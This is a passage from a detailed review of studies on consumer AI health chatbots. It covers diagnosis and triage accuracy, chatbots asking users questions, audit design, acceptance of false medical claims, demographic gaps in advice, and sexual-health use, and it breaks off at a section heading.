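Most of the Oxford control group searched the web, so the trial partly compared chatbots with search engines. The search engines were better at helping people name a condition, perhaps because readers of a health website can compare their symptoms with a page about a single condition. A control group today would often see AI-written summaries above the search results, which *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes as standard in many search engines. Few people saw them when the Oxford trial took place.

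Chatbots do better when the task is to find a fact. In a trial that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, Simmich (2025), *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland to use Microsoft Copilot or Google to answer questions about finding health services, such as which agency handles applications for aged care. Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google.

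Copilot users did clearly better than Google users on two of the eight tasks. Of the Copilot users, 84% named the right service for aged-care applications, compared with 58% of Google users. They also listed an average of 4.67 of the six criteria for a travel allowance, compared with 3.43. Google users more often gave a correct phone number for a helpline (79% against 64%), but the sample was so small that this gap could be due to chance. Google users also said they were more willing to adopt their tool.

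These questions required little judgement from users, because the scenarios stated what the person needed and participants could paste the full text into Copilot. The trial also used a free version, and Simmich found in September 2024 that the paid tools were substantially more accurate. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well Copilot users would do with symptoms, or how well people do with the tools available now.

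A much larger comparison, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (NCT07250516), enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. According to a copy of the registry entry at Syfrah (2025), each person read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and the level of care without help, and then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results, and the researchers do not appear to have published any since.

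Because everyone gives a first answer, the researchers can calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which the Oxford trial's design does not allow. However, they exclude search engine users who finish in under 180 seconds and DeepSeek users who finish in under 360 seconds. The stricter limit could bias the comparison, since it may remove more careless participants from the DeepSeek group and so raise its score.

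### Will people answer a chatbot's questions?

If users leave out important details, the chatbot can ask for them. Older symptom checkers have always done this, using a fixed set of questions. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* tested the NHS 111 online checker, ChatGPT and Gemini on ten written cases in September 2025. The NHS checker flagged three emergencies on its opening page and asked between 8 and 22 questions in each of the other seven cases. ChatGPT asked one follow-up question, about an ankle sprain, and Gemini asked none. The chatbots had less need to ask questions because the written cases were complete, which real users' messages seldom are.

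In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied whether people would put up with more questions from a chatbot. The Google researchers built Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks users about their situation, and improved it over four studies with 163 people in total. Participants brought their own health questions instead of acting out a scenario.

In the first study, ten people tried two versions of a chatbot. One answered straight away and then asked questions, and the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight people preferred the version that asked questions first. One participant said it felt more like talking to a doctor, and another was relieved not to have to work out how much to say.

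The second study showed that a chatbot's design can lead users to leave its questions unanswered. The new version wrote longer replies and put its questions in the middle or at the end. Only one of ten participants answered them directly, whereas everyone had answered the questions from the version that held back its answer. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others thought they were optional. "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about," one said. The same people liked the long replies, so shortening them would also have had a drawback.

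The researchers therefore put questions in the main column of the screen and the best answer so far in a panel beside it. In the third study, six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column, which they found simpler.

In the last study, 130 people used both the two-column Wayfinding AI and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash (a 2025 model), in random order. The ordinary model's first reply contained no question 90.1% of the time, while Wayfinding AI's contained a specific question about the user's situation 87.7% of the time. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary model, and users spent many of the extra turns answering questions. Conversation length did not differ significantly on other subjects, such as diets or treatments for a known condition.

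Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their situation, and they found its questions more relevant. They had no clear preference for which of the two they would use next time. Sayres and colleagues changed both the questions and the layout, so their results can't show how much each contributed. They collected only participants' opinions and did not check whether the answers were right.

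### Does asking improve the diagnosis?

A later Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy. It offered a chatbot to Fitbit users in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about their symptoms. At the end of the conversation or two weeks later, the app asked whether a health care provider had diagnosed them.

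The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the chatbot. In the first, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The second asked a fixed set of questions that doctors learn in training, about when the problem began, where it was, how severe it was and what made it better or worse. The third covered the same topics but could rephrase or skip questions. The fourth and fifth, both developed from Wayfinding AI, chose their own questions, and the fourth also gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn.

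Clinicians checked 517 conversations from people who had reported a diagnosis. They counted the chatbot as right if the reported diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The two versions that used doctors' standard questions were right in 77.51% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions were right in 72.07%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the four did significantly better than the version that let the user lead the conversation.

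Breda and colleagues report that interviewing gave an average of "27.57% higher accuracy", which could mean a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The four interviewing versions were right about 75% of the time. If the gain is relative, the user-led version was right in about 59% of cases, and interviewing added about 16 percentage points. If the gain is in points, the user-led version was right in only about 47%. The paper's text doesn't make clear which is meant. An automated grader judged the five versions together to be right in 72.6% of a larger set of 1,228 cases, which fits the smaller gain slightly better. This makes 16 points the safer figure to quote, but it isn't certain because the grader was more lenient than the clinicians.

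Some user-led conversations also ended without a list of possible diagnoses, so part of the difference may come from the missing list rather than from missing information.

When the researchers gave the finished conversations to newer, stronger Gemini models, accuracy rose only slightly. This suggests that much of the remaining error came from what the conversations contained, or from illnesses that nobody can identify without an examination. The test did not measure whether the newer models would have asked better questions.

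Users don't always answer the questions a chatbot asks. One user began with "Fatigue", and the chatbot replied with a list of questions about how long it had lasted, whether it was constant, how severe it was and what other symptoms there were. The user typed "Headache", and the chatbot sent another list of questions, this time about headaches. The user reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition, but the clinicians judged that the conversation did not contain enough information to support it. This user might have given more information if the chatbot had asked one question at a time.

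### How far the SymptomAI result goes

The researchers scored accuracy against the diagnoses participants said a provider had given them. Some participants will have misremembered, and some providers will have been wrong. Only 9% of those who completed a conversation reported a usable diagnosis. The researchers also removed conversations that had too little information for any medical assessment, which excluded some of the cases where missing information did the most harm. A separate check on 1,509 people from a general survey panel found similar accuracy, but those people had filled in a structured questionnaire about their symptoms, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy in conversations.

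SymptomAI's lists of diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, with about 2.6 times the odds of being right. The clinicians could not examine the person or ask questions. Doctors who ran their own interviews might have done better, so the result shows how well the model interprets a conversation, not how it compares with a medical appointment.

Breda and colleagues compare SymptomAI's accuracy with the 34.5% from Oxford, which measures something different. SymptomAI counted as right if its list included the diagnosis. The closest Oxford figures are therefore the shares of conversations in which a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, from 65.7% for GPT-4o to 73.2% for Command R+. The Oxford participants then left about half of those right answers out of their own. The SymptomAI study did not test whether Fitbit users could pick the right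 diagnosis out of five, or measure what they understood, what care they chose or what they did next.

### What newer models have and haven't fixed

All three models in the Oxford trial are now old. One of its researchers, a GP, addresses this in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, writing that studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain. This only partly answers the objection, because triage tests on written cases can't show whether users now take in more of what they read.

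In 2026, chatbots still tend to wait for users to volunteer information. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested three of OpenAI's GPT-6 models with simulated patients who had different speaking styles. The models scored between 9.46 and 11.58 points higher with a type of patient who volunteered more information. In one example, a patient asked GPT-6 Sol to keep to the point, and the model complied but stopped gathering information that would have been useful. Simulated patients can show that a model stops asking questions, but they are a poor guide to how large this gap would be with real people.

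Other tests from 2026 treat asking questions as a separate skill. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, includes cases with too little information to choose a level of care, where the correct response is to ask for what is missing and give brief safety advice in the meantime. *ELICITED* (2026) had GPT-5.6 and several other models question patients based on health records. The models differed most in later rounds, once they had covered the obvious questions. Those that mixed specific questions with open ones, which let patients raise something unexpected, tended to collect more of the relevant facts.

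*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app, compared a chatbot that had few instructions with two versions that took people step by step through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better matched to the person's health, and about equally safe. Participants who had structured conversations were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. These people were already due to see a doctor, so the trial did not test whether they could decide on their own to seek care.

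Newer systems have therefore made progress on the first of the two Oxford losses. A chatbot that interviews its users collects more information and is more likely to list the right diagnosis, as SymptomAI showed with real patients. Ordinary chatbots may not offer this benefit because, according to Breda and colleagues, all the major consumer products still let the user lead the conversation.

No published trial appears to have measured whether people who use a chatbot that interviews them, or any model from late 2025 or 2026, name the right condition and choose the right care more often than people who use a search engine.

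## Answers about health

Accuracy audits test a chatbot's answers without involving users, so they measure how good the advice a user could receive is, but not whether she would understand or follow it. Their results vary widely. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that OpenAI's health chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, reported a rate of 5.5% for psychiatric emergencies. Clinicians call this error under-triage, and they call advising more urgent care than a case needs over-triage. The two teams tested different models on different illnesses, but they also designed their tests differently, which can change a result as much as switching models.

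### How researchers build an audit

Some researchers test chatbots on questions that patients have posted online, and others write vignettes, which are short made-up cases with an agreed correct answer. The mix of cases can inflate a chatbot's score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of care 89.11% of the time, but half of its 50 vignettes described patients who needed an emergency department immediately. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% without recommending too little care for anyone. Among real users, few of whom have an emergency, it would be wrong nearly every time.

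The accuracy of a chatbot's answer also depends on how much information the question contains. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, whose work was covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and ScienceAlert, asked 21 models for possible diagnoses. The models failed to suggest the right set of conditions more than 80% of the time when given only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms. Accuracy rose above 90% when they had examination findings and lab results, but people at home seldom have that information.

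The wording of a question may also affect how safely a chatbot answers. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* describes a test of 24 dangerous joint problems, each phrased in three ways. The model under-triaged 10 of the 24 when the prompt was written for a patient, six when it was written for a general physician and three when it was written for a specialist. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few cases, but an audit that uses doctors' language may make a chatbot look safer than it is for novices.

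Most audits send one message and grade one reply. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) kept the first reply even when the model asked for more information. This makes the test repeatable, but it treats a chatbot's sensible question as its final answer.

Graders then compare each reply with the agreed answer, though experts often disagree about what that answer should be. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the urgency of the study's 112 vignettes on a four-level scale. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63.1% of the time. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies as defined by the levels the researchers had set in advance, but 8.1% of the cases that at least three quarters of the clinicians called emergencies.

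Reported error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. The lowest rate may partly reflect a narrow definition that counted only errors likely to cause harm. The review covers tools built for triage, not general-purpose chatbots, but the same problem arises with both.

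### Questions written to provoke mistakes

In April 2026 Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit in BMJ Open that found about half of chatbots' health answers problematic. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, they tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. Each chatbot answered 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers, and HealthDay (2026) reports that 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

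An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay user to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on the other three subjects. They answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two questions. None produced a fully accurate list of references.

Tiller and colleagues chose subjects that attract misinformation and wrote questions to push the models towards bad advice. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but they acknowledge that it may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The 49.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots mislead people who ask ordinary questions. Every company in the audit has also released newer models since February 2025.

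Open questions made up half of the audit but produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic replies. They typically asked for a list, whereas closed questions often had a single correct answer. Someone who wants advice is more likely to ask which treatments might help than whether a particular statement is true, so in this respect the open questions are closer to ordinary use.

Draelos and colleagues found lower figures when they tested four older chatbots on patients' own requests for medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises their audit. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama), and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% (Claude) to 13% (GPT-4o and Llama). The two audits defined a problematic answer separately, so the difference can't be attributed to the questions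 alone.

### False claims in clinical language

Sometimes the false claim is already in the user's message. A person might paste in a hospital letter that contains a mistake, or ask about a remedy from social media. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested whether models would notice, and published the results in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that they put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3 and Gemma. (The press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.)

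The researchers tested the models on three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases that physicians wrote and checked. In one note, the invented advice was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet. The models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit texts.

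Clinical language probably explains only part of this gap. According to Mount Sinai, the two sets of texts made different false claims, though Science-Based Medicine describes them as the same claims in two styles. The Reddit myths were already circulating, so the models' training text probably contained many corrections of them, but it could not have contained corrections of recommendations that the researchers had just made up.

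A second result also suggests that authority alone has little effect. Across all the material, models accepted 32% of false claims that were worded neutrally. Adding that a senior doctor endorsed the claim raised this rate to 35%, and warning of dire consequences raised it to 34%. Most other rhetorical tricks, such as saying that many people believed the claim, lowered it.

Differences between models were much larger. GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the small model Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64%. Some models with extra medical training did worse than general-purpose ones. Models had to either accept or reject each claim, so they could not get credit for a doubtful or partial answer.

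Novices usually write informally, so the Reddit figure is the better guide to most of their questions. The discharge-note figure applies to people who upload medical records, as many of the AI users in KFF's poll had done. They rely on the chatbot to explain the record, and few could spot an error in it themselves.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues, also at Mount Sinai, tested it between 9 and 11 January, when it ran on GPT-5-mini. They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

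The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered a misleading opinion, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. Each of these four details had two options, so there were 16 versions of every vignette and 960 questions in all.

Each prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one letter:

- A: monitor at home
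- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The prompt also included instructions to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if the chatbot would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to decide which letters were correct. Half the vignettes had one correct letter, and the other half, the "edge cases", had two acceptable neighbouring letters.

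Among the vignettes with one correct letter, ChatGPT Health was more accurate in the middle of the scale than at the ends. It was right in 93.0% of B cases and 76.9% of C cases, but in only 35.2% of A cases and 48.4% of D cases. It sent none of the A cases to the emergency department, and most of its errors on these mild cases were one step too cautious. It over-triaged 95.3% of the A cases without test results, compared with 34.4% of those with results.

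The 52% is the share of answers to the remaining D cases in which the chatbot chose C for a patient who needed an emergency department. These cases came from only four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin). Each vignette had 16 versions, giving 64 answers in total. The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 33 of them, 28 of which were for asthma.

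In the asthma case, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In one reply, ChatGPT Health correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 cases to the emergency department. The researchers reported this set separately, but if they had pooled the two sets, the under-triage rate would have been 33 out of 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot fails people with emergencies, because the researchers did not draw their cases from users' actual emergencies.

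### What happened when others repeated the test

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the plain version of each vignette, without the misleading opinions or obstacles to care, and tried four formats. The first was the original prompt, and the second kept its wording but removed the instructions on how to answer. The other two retold each case in a patient's words without changing the facts; one asked for a free reply and the other for a single letter. Two language models then assigned each free reply a letter.

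The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department for the four emergency vignettes. It gives both counts where the two graders disagreed.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, answer instructions removed | Six models, patient's words, free reply | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
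| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

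The same six models under-triaged between 17% and 50% of these emergencies, depending on the format. Without the answer instructions, the rate for the same 24 replies also depended on the grader, working out to 46% from one grader's letters and 25% from the other's.

The 50% figure makes the free replies look more alarming than they were, because every reply graded below D received a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. For asthma without test results, they advised being seen within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department. The scale has no letter for same-day care, so the graders gave this advice the same C as a recommendation to see a doctor within two days.

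The correct answer for asthma is also in some doubt. A physician who reviewed a sample of the free replies, without seeing the graders' letters, did not agree that the asthma case needed an emergency department, and rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe. This was one physician's opinion of a small sample, whereas three physicians had originally agreed that the answer was D.

### Two conclusions that go too far

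*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai's press release about the original study, said that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. This is accurate for the four vignettes, but it does not support the broader claim that chatbots miss half of emergencies, because the figure comes from two conditions, one product and one prompt. The press release also noted that the tool handled textbook emergencies well.

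The replication does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use the product in their region and tested other models instead. On the plain versions of the four vignettes, ChatGPT Health had chosen D for three and C for one, an under-triage rate of 25%. That is closer than 52% to the newer models' 17%, but four answers are too few to show whether the newer models are safer.

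An earlier version of the replication supported the opposite conclusion, that chatbots triage well if people can talk to them naturally. Its first experiment used 17 cases that the team had generated with language models. Accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with messages in a patient's words. In a separate test of one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a lettered option, but recommended it in all 25 free-text replies. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed nearly the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

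The second experiment, which used the original 60 vignettes, had the opposite result. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt and 78.7% when the models replied freely to the patient's words. It was highest, at 84.4%, when the models read the patient's words but answered with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew the claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage. They also note that they collected new replies in each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

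Neither experiment included a conversation. In the second, about 60% of the free replies made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question, but nobody answered. The patient's next message might have led to better advice, or it might have left out the decisive symptom, as participants' messages often did in the Oxford trial. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's answers so that researchers can grade the advice the chatbot gives after asking its questions.

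According to Pulse, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The first point is fair, since few users demand a single-letter answer and forbid questions, but the replication gives no reason to think that removing those constraints would have improved the score. The updates mean that a result from January 2026 can't describe the current product, but they don't show that the current product is safer.

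### When a friend says it's nothing serious

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a misleading opinion from someone else could change the advice, but mostly in edge cases, where two levels of care were acceptable. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 edge cases (13.3%) with such an opinion, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one.

The study's summary describes this as friends or family playing down symptoms and the chatbot recommending less urgent care, but the detailed results show that some of the opinions were false alarms. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. Of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted.

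In the clearer cases, the opinions had no significant effect. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) shows that the chatbot under-triaged 20 of 112 urgent or emergency cases without an opinion and 15 of 112 with one. A friend's remark might change a borderline decision, but the study gives no evidence that it makes ChatGPT Health miss an obvious emergency.

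### Unequal advice for the same symptoms

The same study found no significant difference in under-triage by race or sex. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of urgent or emergency cases with a Black patient and 14.3% of those with a white patient. The rates were also 17.0% for women and 14.3% for men. There were so few errors that the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower than the rate for white patients to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis case with test results, the chatbot under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, a difference that is worth following up but could easily be due to chance.

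Averaging over many illnesses can also hide a large gap in one of them. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) kept the symptoms the same and changed only the patient's age and sex. The symptoms were two weeks of constant headache, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These can be signs of raised pressure in the skull, which needs urgent investigation. Wong sent each version 30 times to three 2026 models.

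| Share sent to an emergency department | Women aged 25 | Men aged 25 | Women aged 65 | Men aged 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to the models settling on a different diagnosis for young women, idiopathic intracranial hypertension. This is a rise in pressure inside the skull with no known cause, and it mostly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors often manage it through outpatient clinics, although it can cause permanent loss of sight. For men, the models more often suggested a possible tumour, which calls for an emergency scan. The gap disappears at 65, when idiopathic intracranial hypertension is rare in both sexes.

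This fits the age pattern but does not explain everything. Gemini mentioned a possible mass or tumour for 87% of the 25-year-old women but advised none of them to go to an emergency department. Claude diagnosed the condition in 87% of 38-year-old women and advised all of them to go. The diagnosis clearly influences the advice, but age or sex must also affect it in some other way.

Wong did not ask clinicians which advice was right, so the advice to men may have been too urgent, rather than the advice to women not urgent enough. Many of the replies that recommended a doctor's appointment also recommended prompt assessment. The models had to give a diagnosis and an action in one reply, without asking follow-up questions, so age and sex may have affected the advice more than they would in a conversation. But a user who mentions being a 25-year-old woman cannot know that a man who sent the same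 message would have received different advice.

### Audits of models from 2026

The most thorough recent audit covers breathing problems. In July 2026 Xiao and colleagues put 150 patient questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through their ordinary websites. The questions were split equally among low-risk, moderate-risk and emergency cases. Two respiratory physicians graded the replies without knowing which model had written them.

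An acceptable reply had to be accurate apart from minor omissions, contain no major safety error, mention every essential warning sign and recommend care that was urgent enough. A general suggestion to consult a doctor could not make up for failing any of these criteria.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
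| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, emergencies only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Same advice when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The emergency figures are based on 50 questions, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8.0% is four replies. A third of the test questions concerned emergencies, far more than in ordinary use, where the overall rates would probably be lower. The last row means that 9 of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 pairs of replies, and 23 of Grok's, differed enough to lead a patient to act differently. Xiao and colleagues asked the questions again about ten days later, so changes to the websites in between may have caused some of these differences.

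In psychiatric cases, by contrast, chatbots strongly tend to overstate urgency. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 models, most released between March 2025 and March 2026. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The models chose the right level of urgency for only 19.6% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. Even if nobody is harmed at the time, people sent to hospital needlessly may later ignore the same advice when it is right.

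These chatbots had an easier task than they would with real users, because the test messages contained every fact needed for the decision and had a median length of 564 words. They still missed 23 of 415 emergencies, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Their responses often described the person as deteriorating badly but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases.

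The results of smaller audits vary with the subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports on 44 answers about a wrist injury, 11 from each of four chatbots. Four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained something inaccurate or misleading, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. None of the 44 was potentially harmful. Eleven answers are too few to show that a chatbot is reliable, since a chatbot that gets a fifth of its answers wrong would still get all 11 right in about one audit out of 12.

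Some models still often invent references. In the rosacea study, GPT-5.2 fabricated between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated between 10.0% and 58.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

### What has improved

The best evidence of progress comes from tests that put the same cases to older and newer models. In the psychiatric audit, the newer version of a model was not always better at triage than the older one. Overall accuracy rose by 25.0 percentage points for Gemini Pro and 6.8 for Grok, but fell by 2.7 for GPT-5 and 5.4 for Claude Sonnet. The share of emergencies that the model recognised rose for Claude Sonnet and Grok, stayed the same for GPT-5 and fell by 3.6 points for Gemini Pro.

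Stronger models show a clearer advantage when they have to manage a whole conversation. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,200 scenarios in which a simulated patient wanted help with tasks such as booking an appointment or renewing a prescription. The researchers, who work at Amazon, had a panel of language models grade the conversations and checked its grades against those of clinicians. The weakest models passed on triage in 32% of cases and the strongest in 88%. The strongest models failed on clinical safety and on carrying out tasks correctly in only 1% to 3% of cases.

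Current chatbots also seem to handle well-known emergencies reliably. ChatGPT Health recognised all 128 textbook cases, and the six newer models recognised ketoacidosis with test results in every format. Chatbots have more trouble with emergencies where the patient still seems fairly well and the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

### Errors of omission

Many of the remaining errors are omissions. In the respiratory audit, 18 of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 replies were unacceptable. Only five contained a major safety error and seven under-triaged the patient, so at least six must have failed for another reason, such as leaving out an essential warning sign.

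*Large language models for late-life depression*, a benchmark from September 2026, measured omissions. Where warning signs were relevant, ChatGPT covered all of them in 80.0% of replies, Gemini in 70.0% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 56.7%. Replies should also tell the person which changes mean they need help sooner, which clinicians call safety-netting. ChatGPT did this fully in 73.3% of the relevant replies, Gemini in 63.3% and Doubao in 50.0%.

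Omissions are particularly hard for novices to detect. Novices can look up a false statement, but checking every statement in a reply may not reveal that a warning is missing. A person with a chest infection who doesn't know that blue lips are a danger sign won't notice that the chatbot didn't mention them.

Omissions also occur when users ask a chatbot to do a task rather than explain something. Vatanparvar and colleagues found that models often carried out an administrative request without asking about the patient's symptoms. A chatbot can therefore book the appointment a patient asked for without finding out that she needs care sooner.

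## Answers about sex and sexual health

Someone worried about a missed pill or a possible infection may be too embarrassed to ask a doctor, and may need to hide the question from a parent or partner. Ms. Magazine's *Don't Let AI Become the New Sex Educator for Adolescents* quotes a 16-year-old who saw no point in searching Google "when I can just ask ChatGPT for exactly what I am looking for".

Questions about sex and sexual health raise problems that most health questions don't. Some remedies work only if taken within a few days, so an omission can do as much harm as an error. Where abortion is illegal, a record of the conversation could be used against the user. Companies filter sexual content, especially for minors, and these filters may also block basic health facts.

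### Who asks

In January 2026, a consumer website about medical tests surveyed 2,520 Americans aged 18 to 29 through questionnaires inside phone apps. About 20% had asked a chatbot about sexually transmitted infections (STIs). Roughly half of those, or about 250 people, wanted a diagnosis, and three quarters of them later got tested. Of those tested, 31% said the chatbot had been wrong.

That figure is weak evidence of how well chatbots diagnose infections. Because 31% of the people tested were positive, a chatbot that told everyone they had no infection would have been wrong just as often. Most of the reported errors were false alarms. Among people told they had an infection, 53% later tested negative, while 15% of those told they had none tested positive. The survey relies on respondents' memories and misses infections in people who skipped the test because the chatbot had reassured them.

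The UK figures are even less reliable. Asda Online Doctor's *The risky rise of AI medical advice* reports that 38% of people over 16 have used AI for sexual health advice. Ofcom found that 54% of adults use AI tools. If both figures were right, about seven in ten AI users would have asked about sexual health, which is hard to believe. Asda Online Doctor also has a commercial interest in the subject.

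Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) is a better source on minors. It presents a 2025 survey by Thorn, a nonprofit that works on children's safety online. Vilcarino's *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (2026) puts the sample at just over 1,000 people aged 9 to 17. Thorn found that 18% had used a chatbot to find information about sexual health and 21% to get advice about romantic feelings. Vilcarino gives 26% and 31%, which appear to be shares of the 67% who use chatbots.

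Thorn also asked about online sexual interactions, which 27% of the sample had experienced in 2025. Fifteen per cent turned to AI afterwards, compared with 7% of those who had been bullied or made uncomfortable online. The comparison suggests that the 15% is a share of the children who had such an interaction, which would be only about 40 children. Thorn's figures don't show whether the chatbot's reply helped. The survey also found that more 9-to-12-year-olds than before told nobody about harmful experiences.

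*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 American adults who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Ten had made decisions based on the answers, including changing their birth control and managing symptoms during an abortion at home. Four had never tried to check the answers. "I don't ever sit there and question it," one said. The researchers picked participants for variety, so these counts don't estimate how common such behaviour is.

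### How experts grade the answers

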